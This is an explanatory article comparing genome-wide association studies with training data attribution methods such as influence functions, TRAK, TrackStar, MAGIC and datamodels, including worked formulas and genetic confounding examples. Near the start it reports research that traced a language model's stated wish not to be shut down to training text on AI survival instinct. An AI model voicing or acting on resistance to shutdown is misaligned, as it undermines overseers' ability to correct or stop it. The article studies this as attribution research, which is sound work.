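# Training data attribution and genome-wide association studies: which statistical lessons carry over

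## What do genome-wide association studies and training data attribution measure?

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, statistically tests very many places in human DNA, one after another, for a link with a trait such as height or diabetes. Training data attribution methods in machine learning estimate how much each training example, such as a document or an image, contributed to something a trained model does. Both start with an outcome and a huge list of possible contributors, and produce a number for each contributor. Geneticists usually date the first GWAS to 2005, though *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* notes that some prefer to count from 2007, when a much larger study led to rapid growth in the field. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces attribution for deep neural networks to 2017, when Koh and Liang borrowed a tool from an older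 branch of statistics.

Geneticists have found more associations for height than for any other human trait. The first scan covered nearly 5,000 people and linked height to variation in one gene, *HMGA2*, a result that was confirmed in about 19,000 more people, according to *The role of height-associated loci identified in genome wide association studies*. Fifteen years later, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, pooled 281 studies with up to 5.4 million participants and tested 1,385,132 variants, meaning positions where people's DNA differs. They found 12,111 variants with a strong and roughly independent link to height, concentrated in about a fifth of the genome.

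Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) examined a language model's reply to a user that expressed a wish not to be shut down. It scored passages of training text by how much each would raise the probability of that reply, using models of several sizes. For a model with 810 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the top passages shared strings of words with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For a model with 52 billion, the top passages dealt with survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

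### The scan, one variant at a time

About 99.9% of the letters in human DNA are the same from one person to the next, according to *Tracing the Genetic Footprints of the UK National Health Service* (2026). A variant is a position where the letter differs between people. For example, some people carry an A where others carry a G. Everyone has two copies of the position, one from each parent, so a person can be AA, AG or GG. Geneticists record the number of copies of the rarer letter as 0, 1 or 2. Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues report in *Social-Science Genomics* that reading roughly a million such positions costs about $30 a person, which partly explains why the studies got so big.

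The scan then runs a small regression for each variant *j*:

y = μ + βⱼxⱼ + covariates + error

Here y is a person's trait, xⱼ is that person's count at the variant, μ is a baseline, and βⱼ is the average difference in the trait associated with one more copy. The covariates usually include age and a few summary measures of ancestry, which help keep differences between ancestry groups from being mistaken for effects of DNA. The error term contains everything else about the person. For example, at the variant rs2463169, Yengo and colleagues estimated β at 0.034 standard deviations of height per copy among participants of mostly African ancestry. If a standard deviation is around 7 cm, each copy is associated with about a quarter of a centimetre of extra height.

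Benjamin and colleagues give two reasons for not putting all the variants into one regression. Studies typically have more variants than people, and some variants are perfectly correlated with each other, so the regression has no unique solution. Testing one variant at a time avoids both problems, but each coefficient then includes some of the effects of the variants left out.

Each regression also yields a p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least that strong if the variant had no link with the trait. The 0.05 threshold used in much of science is too lenient for a genome-wide scan, because about 69,000 of the 1,385,132 variants would pass by chance even if none had anything to do with height. Geneticists therefore require p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole scan to roughly 5%.

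The million is an estimate of how many independent tests a scan amounts to, given that neighbouring variants largely repeat each other. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* gives the calculation for people of European descent. Testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests, and the genome has some 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, estimated the threshold by permutation. They took real British genotypes, shuffled the data to break any true link with disease, and measured how small a p-value chance alone could produce. Their estimate was about 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, close to the conventional threshold. Benjamin and colleagues point out that African-ancestry samples need a stricter threshold,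 because neighbouring variants repeat each other less and a scan therefore contains well over a million independent tests.

*Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* connects the original proposal for the threshold to the many false positives in candidate-gene studies at the time, in which researchers picked a few plausible genes in advance and tested only those. With such a strict threshold, a scan misses many real signals unless its sample is very large. The strongest single variants for body mass index explain about 0.3% of the variation between people, and those for years of education about 0.02%. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a study needs around 13,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the body-mass variants, and around 200,000 for the education variants.

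### Linkage disequilibrium, heritability and the polygenic score

Linkage disequilibrium is correlation between variants. Parents pass on DNA in long chunks, so letters that sit close together on a chromosome tend to travel together, and a variant that does nothing can look exactly as important as its busy neighbour. Write αₖ for the true effect of variant *k*, and rⱼₖ for the covariance between variants *j* and *k* once the covariates are accounted for. If no environmental confounding remains, the coefficient from the scan is

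βⱼ = Σₖ (rⱼₖ / rⱼⱼ) αₖ

which is a blend of the variant's own effect and those of everything correlated with it. A hit therefore marks a neighbourhood. The variant rs2463169 may be a case in point: its estimated effect was 0.034 in the African-ancestry group and practically zero (−0.002) in the European one. Yengo and colleagues allow that the effect might really differ, but they also suggest that the true cause could be a nearby variant that travels with rs2463169 in one group more than in the other.

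Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a population that is due to genetic differences. Narrow-sense heritability counts only additive effects, so h² = Var(g) / Var(y), where g is the sum of a person's variant counts, each multiplied by its true effect. Estimates depend heavily on what is measured. For height, Benjamin and colleagues quote about 90% from twin studies and about 45% from genome-wide data. They attribute most of the difference to the lower figure covering only what the measured variants can capture. The gap between family-based estimates and the share that identified variants explain is called "missing heritability". Heritability describes differences between people and doesn't determine whether a trait can change. Average height, for example, rose substantially as nutrition improved, even though height is highly heritable.

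A polygenic score uses the scan's results to predict a person's trait. It multiplies the person's count at each variant by that variant's estimated effect and adds up the products: Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ. In practice, researchers first adjust the effects for linkage disequilibrium to avoid counting the same signal twice. Yengo and colleagues' score, built from their 12,111 variants, accounted for about 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry, who made up three quarters of the sample, but only about 10% among people of mostly African ancestry.

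### Attribution as a counterfactual

The obvious way to find the source of a model's answer is to search the training data for that answer. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI did this with the sum 36 + 59 and found the problem several times with its answer, 95, according to GeekWire. These matches make copying quite plausible but don't prove it, since a model that had seen plenty of other sums might have answered 95 without them.

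Attribution researchers therefore pose a counterfactual question: what would the model have done had this example been absent? Let D be the training set, and let f(D) be a number that describes the behaviour of a model trained on D, for instance the log-probability of a particular reply. The query is the output under study. The leave-one-out effect of an example z is then

f(D without z) − f(D)

If the reply becomes less likely without z, z was supporting it. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, describe this kind of retraining as the common standard for measuring an example's importance. An attribution score is a method's estimate for one example and one query, and a positive score usually means support. Deng and colleagues list methods that score single tokens (words or pieces of words), groups of examples or whole domains of data, so z need not be a document.

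Some methods target a slightly different quantity. Anthropic asked about the effect of *adding* a copy of a passage. Influence functions approximate the effect of slightly reweighting an example. For neural networks, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats their scores as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct forecast of retraining without it. These questions are related, but a method can do well on one and worse on another.

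Genetic effects have a counterfactual definition too. Benjamin and colleagues imagine an experiment that assigns DNA letters at random at conception, and define the effect of a variant as the resulting difference in average outcomes. Both fields ask the same kind of causal question, which is why they are worth comparing.

### How the two line up

| Genetics | Attribution | How good is the match? |
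|---|---|---|
| Variant | Training example | Loose. A person always has some letter at a position; removing a document leaves nothing in its place. |
| Person | Trained model | Exact in form if researchers train many models on different data. False if they have one model. |
| Trait | Behaviour on a query | Exact in form: one number per person, or per model. |
| Genotype, a row of 0s, 1s and 2s | List of included data, a row of 0s and 1s | Nearly exact. A document can also appear many times. |
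| Environment | Training randomness, from initialisation and data order | Loose. Environments can vary with ancestry; a random seed need not vary with the data. |

One method fits the table almost line for line. A datamodel is a regression that predicts a trained model's output from which examples were in its training set. To fit one, researchers train many models, each on a different subset of the data, set xⱼ to 1 if example *j* was in the subset and 0 if not, and estimate

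f = μ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ + error

That is almost the same regression geneticists use, with models in place of people. The main difference is that it includes all the training examples at once, much as a polygenic score combines many variants, whereas a GWAS tests variants one at a time.

### Where the comparison strains

Most attribution on large language models doesn't look like that, because there is only one model to study. A GWAS of one person is impossible, because its coefficients are average differences between groups of people. They can't explain why a particular woman is tall. Attribution usually tries to give that kind of explanation, such as why a particular model gave a particular reply. Researchers can attempt this because they can read every parameter of the model and calculate how a small change to each would affect the output, which geneticists can't do for a growing child.

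A single model provides no variation between models, so there is no sampling error to estimate, no ordinary p-value, and no ready counterpart to the genome-wide significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. A genome-wide association study can find no significant variants, but a ranking of training documents always has a top ten, even if none of them had much effect on the model. Heritability has no counterpart either, because it is a share of the variance between individuals.

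Repeating the training helps with part of this. *Small edits, large models* (2026) describes a test on 236 documents, some of which contained advocacy edits to Wikipedia about animal welfare. The researchers trained five times, shuffling the data differently each time, and ranked the documents in each run by their influence on 80 questions about animal welfare. Advocacy edits filled the top ten places in all five runs. On general questions about the same subjects, they filled about half of those places, no more than expected by chance. This is good evidence that data order did not produce the ranking. However, all five runs used the same documents, so in genetic terms they are more like identical twins raised in different homes than like a population.

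Human geneticists also can't choose the causes they study. Researchers can alter an animal's genome and observe what happens, but *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025) explains that doing this to people is neither feasible nor ethical. Geneticists therefore have to compare people as they find them, and those who carry a variant may also share a cuisine or a school system, which can confound the comparison. A child does receive one of each parent's two letters at random, and Benjamin and colleagues show that a regression which controls for the parents' genotypes isolates this random variation. Most published scans can't do that because they use largely unrelated people.

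Attribution researchers are better off here, at least in principle. They can choose at random which documents to include in a training set, so that the documents' origins don't affect the selection. The obstacle is money. In 2023, Anthropic judged repeated retraining prohibitively expensive for its large models, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites the same obstacle as the reason the field still lacks a reliable way to tell whether its methods are improving. Attribution at full scale therefore mostly relies on approximations computed from one model trained on data that wasn't randomised.

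On smaller models, researchers can delete the suspect documents and train again, an experiment that human geneticists can't run. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a test with planted falsehoods, such as training text that places the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, in Canada. Retraining without the ten top-ranked examples for each subject made the false answers rarer than retraining without ten chosen by simpler baseline methods. A planted fact is about the easiest target, since only a handful of documents contain it, and ordinary behaviour can be much harder to trace to particular documents. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to stop a language model from telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Yet filtering out 10% of the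 documents, chosen by a range of attribution methods, did not make the model produce the phrase less often.

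## How are attribution scores computed?

Leave-one-out effects are easy to define, but nobody can compute them at the scale of a language model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced the outputs of a model trained on 365 million passages of web text. Leaving out each passage in turn would have taken 365 million more training runs. Attribution methods avoid this in two main ways. Some use calculus to estimate how a trained model would respond to a small change in its training data. Others, such as datamodels, retrain the model, but only on a manageable number of random subsets of the data.

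### The influence function

The calculus approach comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a result depends on individual data points. Grosse, Bae and colleagues give the derivation in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the source of Anthropic's shutdown example.

Write L(z, θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts example z. Training on N examples tries to minimise the average loss, J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ). Suppose it succeeds and finds the minimum, θ*. Now give one example, zⱼ, a little extra weight ε:

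θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(zⱼ, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model. Setting it to −1/N deletes the example by cancelling its share of the average, and setting it to +1/N adds a second copy of the example.

At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. If ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, then

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(zⱼ, θ*(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε must be zero too. At ε = 0 that gives H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(zⱼ, θ*) = 0, and therefore

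dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zⱼ, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves. The gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters, and H⁻¹ determines how far they move. The same pull moves them further where the curvature is low, because the rest of the data constrain them less there.

The last step goes from the parameters to the behaviour. If f(θ) is the number that describes the query, such as the log-probability of a reply, the chain rule gives the influence of zⱼ on it:

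I(zⱼ) = −∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(zⱼ, θ*)

The signs are easy to mix up. When f is a log-probability, a positive I means that zⱼ supports the reply, since giving it more weight makes the reply more likely. The estimated leave-one-out effect is −I/N because removing a supporting example makes the reply less likely. Some papers omit the minus sign from the formula because they describe the effect of removing an example. When f is a loss, a positive I means that the example made the prediction worse.

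We can try the formula on a training set of four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The model has one parameter, θ, which is its prediction for every number, and the loss on a number z is ½(z − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the true leave-one-out effect is −2. For the estimate, the gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so dθ*/dε = 6. Deleting the 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the estimated change is 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5.

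The estimate falls short because the true response is a curve and the influence function follows its tangent. For these numbers, θ*(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which has a slope of 6 at ε = 0 but gets steeper as ε falls. Deleting the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, which the formula treats as fixed. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining curvature, 0.75, gives the true change of exactly −2. For additions, the formula overestimates the change. It predicts that a second 10 would raise the mean by 1.5, but the actual increase would be 1.2.

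With a million numbers instead of four, this correction would be about one part in a million. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a formula for logistic regression that includes such a correction, but leaves it out because it barely changed the estimates. The correction is no longer so small when a tenth of a training set is deleted at once, because ε is then not small for the group as a whole.

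### What goes wrong in neural networks

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique lowest point, and neural networks break that assumption in two ways. They usually have so many parameters that many different settings fit the data equally well. The curvature is zero along the directions that connect these settings, so H has no inverse. Engineers also tend to stop training early, to save money or to avoid overfitting. The gradient isn't zero where training stops, and the curvature can be negative in some directions.

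The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Without damping, H⁻¹ would multiply an example's pull by a million in a direction where the curvature is one millionth. With λ = 0.001, the multiplier is just under 1,000. Damping is equivalent to penalising any movement away from the trained parameters. Many methods also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, an approximation that never has negative curvature. The choice of λ matters, but Deng and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have no clear ground truth for tuning it.

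Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested what the repaired formula estimates. They deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes after actual training. For logistic regression, the formula matched retraining well. For a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation was −0.55 when they retrained from the original starting point and 0.22 when they continued training from the final parameters without the example. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the two correlations were 0.09 and 0.02. These figures are rough because they rest on only 20 deletions per network, but they are far too low for the formula to forecast retraining usefully.

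The same predictions agreed closely with something else, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The correlations with it were 0.98 for the small network and 0.81 for ResNet-20. If θˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(average change in the training predictions) + ε L(zⱼ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The middle term changes the model's fit to one example. The other two keep the model's training-set predictions and parameters close to their original values. The "average change" is a Bregman divergence, and for common losses it amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the original labels. The formula therefore describes a local adjustment to a finished model rather than retraining without the example.

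Influence functions agree with the PBRF partly by construction, since the damped influence function is its linear approximation. Whether the PBRF is itself useful is a harder question. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough to find influential or mislabelled examples. They also point out that retraining is a flawed standard for a half-trained model, because extra training changes the model whichever example is missing. Grosse and colleagues are more cautious about large language models. They expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and they did not test how well the PBRF captures the events they care about. A high score is therefore fairly direct evidence that an example would push the finished model towards a reply, but weaker evidence that the reply came from that example.

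### Making the calculation affordable

For the 52-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's study, the full curvature matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. No computer can store that many, so every practical method simplifies the matrix.

The most drastic simplification is to drop the curvature altogether and compare gradients. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method of this kind called TracIn. Suppose the optimiser takes one step on example zⱼ at time *t*, with learning rate ηₜ (the size of the step). To a first approximation, the loss on the query z_q falls by ηₜ ∇L(zⱼ, θₜ) · ∇L(z_q, θₜ). If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on one example also helps with the other. TracIn adds up these contributions over the training run:

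TracIn(zⱼ, z_q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(zⱼ, θₜ) · ∇L(z_q, θₜ)

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that in practice the sum runs only over saved checkpoints, assuming each example came up once between consecutive checkpoints. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call unrealistic in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. They also note that TracIn divides up the changes in a fixed run, whereas most other definitions of influence involve a change to the training set. TracIn can therefore credit an example with a drop in loss that another document would have produced anyway.

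People who download a published model usually have no intermediate checkpoints, so they can compare gradients only at the final parameters. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that attribution in this case should measure how sensitive the model is to an example under further training. They trained finished models further, with and without each example, and averaged the results over random data orders. Gradient similarity predicted the differences well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions predicted them more consistently, but never as well as gradient similarity did at its best.

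Grosse and colleagues keep the curvature but compress it, with a technique called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers of the network as independent. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of an incoming activation and a slope at the layer's output. K-FAC assumes that these two quantities are also independent, so that the layer's curvature matrix splits into two small ones, A for the inputs and S for the outputs:

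G ≈ A ⊗ S

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of A multiplies a full copy of S. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while A and S have about a million each. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues used, keeps the main directions that A and S imply but measures the curvature along each one from data. It was about as accurate as an older iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. Grosse and colleagues covered only one type of layer and searched only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some more influential passages than those they reported.

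Another option is to shrink the gradients themselves. In TRAK, Park and colleagues treat the network as linear in its parameters near the trained values. Each example's gradient then acts as its list of input features, and the network becomes an enormous logistic regression. Next they multiply every gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it a great deal while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. With φ for a shortened gradient and Φ for the table of all of them, the score of training example *i* for a query is

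φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for example *i*. An example that the model already gets right with near certainty therefore scores close to zero, however relevant it looks. Finally, TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero. On image and text classifiers it came close to the accuracy of datamodels for less than a hundredth of the computing.

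TRAK was far less successful in a much larger search. Chang and colleagues used it to find sentences that state a given fact, and scored it by how near the top of the ranking the first correct sentence came, with 1 meaning always first. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distractors per query, but only 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences. The researchers attributed most of the failure to the way TRAK computes its gradients and to outlier examples whose gradients are large for almost any query.

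Chang and colleagues' own method, TrackStar, divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, and then projects the gradient down to 65,536 numbers. A curvature correction reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. Finally, TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, so that no document ranks high merely because its gradient is large. This scaling also makes the score a measure of similarity between −1 and 1, which can be used to rank documents but not to predict how much the output would change. The processed gradients work like a search index that can be reused for any later query, and Chang and colleagues used one to search the whole training set of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 160 billion tokens.

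Gradient methods now run on much larger models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. They tested speed on 512 short sequences, far fewer than a search of a full training set would cover.

### Following the training run

The methods so far mostly work from snapshots of the model, whereas trajectory methods follow an example's effect from the step where the model trained on it to the end of training. Suppose omitting an example at some step changes the parameters slightly. In plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies that change by (I − ηH). Along a direction where η times the curvature is 0.01, the change shrinks by 1% per step, and less than 1% of it is left after 500 steps. Where that product is 0.00001, over 99% is left after the same number of steps. Later training can therefore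 erase some effects of an early document and leave others almost intact.

An exact calculation needs the state of the model at every training step, which is usually too much to store. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a less demanding version called SOURCE. It divides the training run into a few segments, treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, and needs only a handful of checkpoints. It can also handle models trained in stages on different datasets, because each stage can be its own segment. In the paper's tests on regression, image and text tasks, SOURCE predicted the effect of removing groups of examples better than existing methods.

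SOURCE also relates damping to the learning rate and the length of training. With a single segment of K steps at learning rate η, its formula is approximately the damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK). A run of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.01. A shorter run at the same learning rate corresponds to stronger damping because the parameters have less time to move along the flat directions.

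Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the slope exactly. They fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. Then they work backwards through the whole training run to find how much a small change in each weight would change the model's result on the query. They calculate this derivative, called a "metagradient", with an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which handled models of up to 2 billion parameters. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, the metagradient doesn't depend on which examples one plans to remove, so a single calculation gives a prediction for every possible subset.

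Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of 1% of the training examples, retraining with the same initialisation and data order, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse as they removed more data, up to 20%, as expected of a linear approximation. MAGIC would also give −1.5 for the four numbers, because it computes the slope exactly but still assumes the effect is linear.

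One drawback of MAGIC is that each query takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. It also needs smooth training, in which small changes to the weights of the data have steady, predictable effects, and many standard set-ups aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often get around this by starting the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used before that point. MAGIC suits a training run planned with attribution in mind better than a model that already exists.

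In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the trajectory methods that need less computation. They left one example out of one training step, reran the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the result with the predicted effect. They traced a large part of the error to the formulas' assumption of plain gradient descent. Most modern models train with AdamW, an optimiser that carries over momentum from earlier steps and adjusts the step size for each parameter. A formula that accounts for AdamW did better in every setting. The table gives rank correlations with the true effects for some of these settings.

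| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even the better formula was nearly useless for the image network at the highest learning rate. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. This makes it harder to trace a behaviour to documents from early in a long run. The AdamW study's correlations are much lower than MAGIC's, but the tests differ. MAGIC computed the curvature exactly and predicted the combined effect of removing many examples, in suitably smooth training set-ups. The AdamW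 study scored single examples at single steps, where the true effects are tiny.

### Datamodels

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced datamodels, which are regressions that predict a model's output from which examples it trained on. Each example's coefficient is its attribution score. The method treats training as a black box, so it needs no gradients or curvature.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 training images. They trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of the images. For each model and each photograph, they recorded the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other. The margin keeps information about the model's confidence that a record of right or wrong would discard.

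They then chose the coefficients β to minimise

average of (recorded margin − predicted margin)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

This is the LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Ilyas and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty, λ, for each photograph by checking predictions on held-out models. This λ is unrelated to damping. The penalty reflects a prior belief that a prediction depends on only some of the training images. Geneticists who study height might hesitate to assume the same about variants, because so many variants affect height.

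The fitted regressions closely predicted the average outputs of newly trained models. The experiment was feasible because each network took only 17 seconds to train. A machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 a day, so training all 300,000 models would take it about a week. Every query could use the same models, since each model can be run on all 60,000 photographs in the collection.

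### An average or a slope

The answers can differ widely, even for the set of four numbers. If we draw random halves of the set, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the pairs that include the 10 have an average mean of 6, and the pairs without it have an average mean of 2. A one-variable regression, like those in a GWAS, would therefore give the 10 an effect of +4. Adding the 10 to the other three numbers raises the mean by only 2, and the influence function gives an effect of 1.5. All three figures are correct, but they measure different effects. The regression figure is the largest because the 10 makes up half of a pair but only a quarter of the full set, and because it takes another number's place in a pair of fixed size.

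Datamodels estimate an average effect over many training sets and random initialisations, much as a GWAS coefficient averages over many people. Influence functions, including the K-FAC and EK-FAC versions, estimate a slope at one trained model, and TrackStar ranks documents by a rescaled version of that slope. TracIn adds up slopes from several points in one training run. MAGIC computes the slope for a complete run with its randomness fixed, while SOURCE approximates an average of such slopes over different data orders. TRAK is a hybrid that averages slopes from several models trained on different subsets of the data.

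An average over training runs can't explain why one model gave a particular reply if that reply depended on random initialisation or data order. Ilyas and Engstrom show that even perfect knowledge of the average would not be enough to predict the result of any one run, although perfect predictions for individual runs could be averaged to get the average.

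## Can confounding mislead attribution as it misled genetics?

A genetic variant can be linked to a trait because it affects the trait, or because the people who carry it differ from everyone else in some other way. The second case is called population stratification, in which ancestry groups differ in how common the variant is and, for unrelated reasons, in the trait. Teaching notes from QIMR, an Australian medical research institute, give a deliberately silly example. If a variant occurs only in ethnic Chinese people, a study that mixes ethnic groups will link it to skill with chopsticks.

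### The haplotype that seemed to prevent diabetes

In the textbook case, Knowler and colleagues (1988) studied 4,920 people from the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, home to many Pima, a people with high rates of type 2 diabetes. They examined Gm3;5,13,14, a haplotype (a set of neighbouring variants inherited together) that affects antibodies. Counts given by QIMR show that people who carried it were far less likely to have diabetes.

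| Group | Diabetes among carriers | Diabetes among non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 23 of 293 (8%) | 1,343 of 4,627 (29%) |
| Half Pima heritage | 5 of 28 (18%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| Full Pima heritage | 12 of 30 (40%) | 1,242 of 2,514 (49%) |

The haplotype is common in Europeans and rare in the Pima, so carrying it was mostly a sign of European ancestry. *Population Genetics*, a lecture from the University of California, San Francisco, gives its frequency as 65.8% among participants with no Indian heritage and 1.6% among those with full Indian heritage. The diabetes rates in these two groups were 18.5% and 39.2%, respectively.

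Within each heritage group, the gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to eight or nine. With only 58 carriers in the two groups, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. UCSF also reports that the odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no association, was 0.27 before adjustment for heritage and 0.83 after it (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.18). A small protective effect is still possible, but the data are no longer good evidence for one.

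The size of such an error follows from a standard formula. Let x be the number of copies a person carries, β the variant's true effect, c the confounder (here, Pima heritage) and γ the confounder's effect on the trait. A regression that leaves out c gives, on average,

β + γ × Cov(x, c) / Var(x)

The second term is the bias. It is zero if the confounder has no effect on the trait or is uncorrelated with the variant. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias.

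### Correcting for ancestry

Knowler and colleagues had a record of each participant's heritage, but most studies don't, and the relevant differences in ancestry can be much subtler. In an example that QIMR takes from Hirschhorn and colleagues, researchers compared tall and short people at more than 100 variants and saw no sign of mixed ancestry. In a larger panel of 2,288 people, they then found a strong association between height and a variant that lets adults digest milk. The variant's frequency differs greatly between northern and southern Europe, and the association became much weaker once they grouped people by ancestry.

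The older remedy for confounding was to study families, but *Mixed logistic regression in genome-wide association studies* explains that recruiting relatives was often impractical, especially once scans needed huge samples. So geneticists developed corrections that work with unrelated people.

Genomic control, introduced in 1999, adjusts each variant's chi-squared statistic, which is roughly the square of the estimated effect divided by its standard error. For variants with no link to the trait, this statistic has a median of about 0.455. Researchers divide the observed median by 0.455 to get an inflation factor, λ, and divide every variant's statistic by λ. This assumes that confounding inflates all the statistics equally and that the typical variant has no real association with the trait. *A method to correct for population structure using a segregation model* notes that the correction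 can be too strict or too lenient, depending on which variants researchers use to estimate λ.

The second assumption fails badly for polygenic traits. *Genome-wide analysis in over 1 million individuals of European ancestry* reports a λ of 1.82 for systolic blood pressure. The usual significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a chi-squared of about 30, so under genomic control a variant would need about 54 before correction. If most of the inflation comes from thousands of real effects, the correction discards real discoveries.

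Principal component analysis, which geneticists adopted widely after 2006, estimates ancestry from the DNA itself. It finds the combinations of variants along which people in the sample differ most. Within Europe, one component often corresponds roughly to how far north or south a person's ancestry lies. Researchers then add each person's coordinates on these components to the regression as covariates. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial, 2021) gives the usual number of components as 5 to 40.

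This correction assumes that the leading components capture the ancestry that matters, and whether they can depends on the amount of data. McKeigue's *Admixture and stratification* gives a rule of thumb based on F_ST, a measure of how far two groups' variant frequencies have diverged. F_ST is roughly 0.05 to 0.15 between continental groups and 0.005 between European ones. With M variants and N people, researchers can detect a division when F_ST exceeds 1/√(MN). Detecting an F_ST of 0.001 therefore takes a million data points, such as 1,000 people measured at 1,000 variants. Small studies can miss a fine division that is still large enough to bias their results.

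A linear mixed model takes account of how closely every pair of people is related. It adds a term g to the usual regression:

y = μ + βⱼxⱼ + g + error, where g has covariance σ²K

K is a table of genetic similarity between all pairs of participants, and σ² sets how closely genetically similar people should resemble each other in the trait. The model accounts for the resemblance expected between distant cousins and estimates a variant's effect from what remains. Brandes and colleagues point out that this can handle finer structure than a few components can. But it corrects for environmental differences only to the extent that they follow relatedness. If the residents of a polluted valley were no more related to each other than to outsiders, K would not reflect their shared exposure. Brandes and colleagues also warn that too strong a correction removes real genetic signal.

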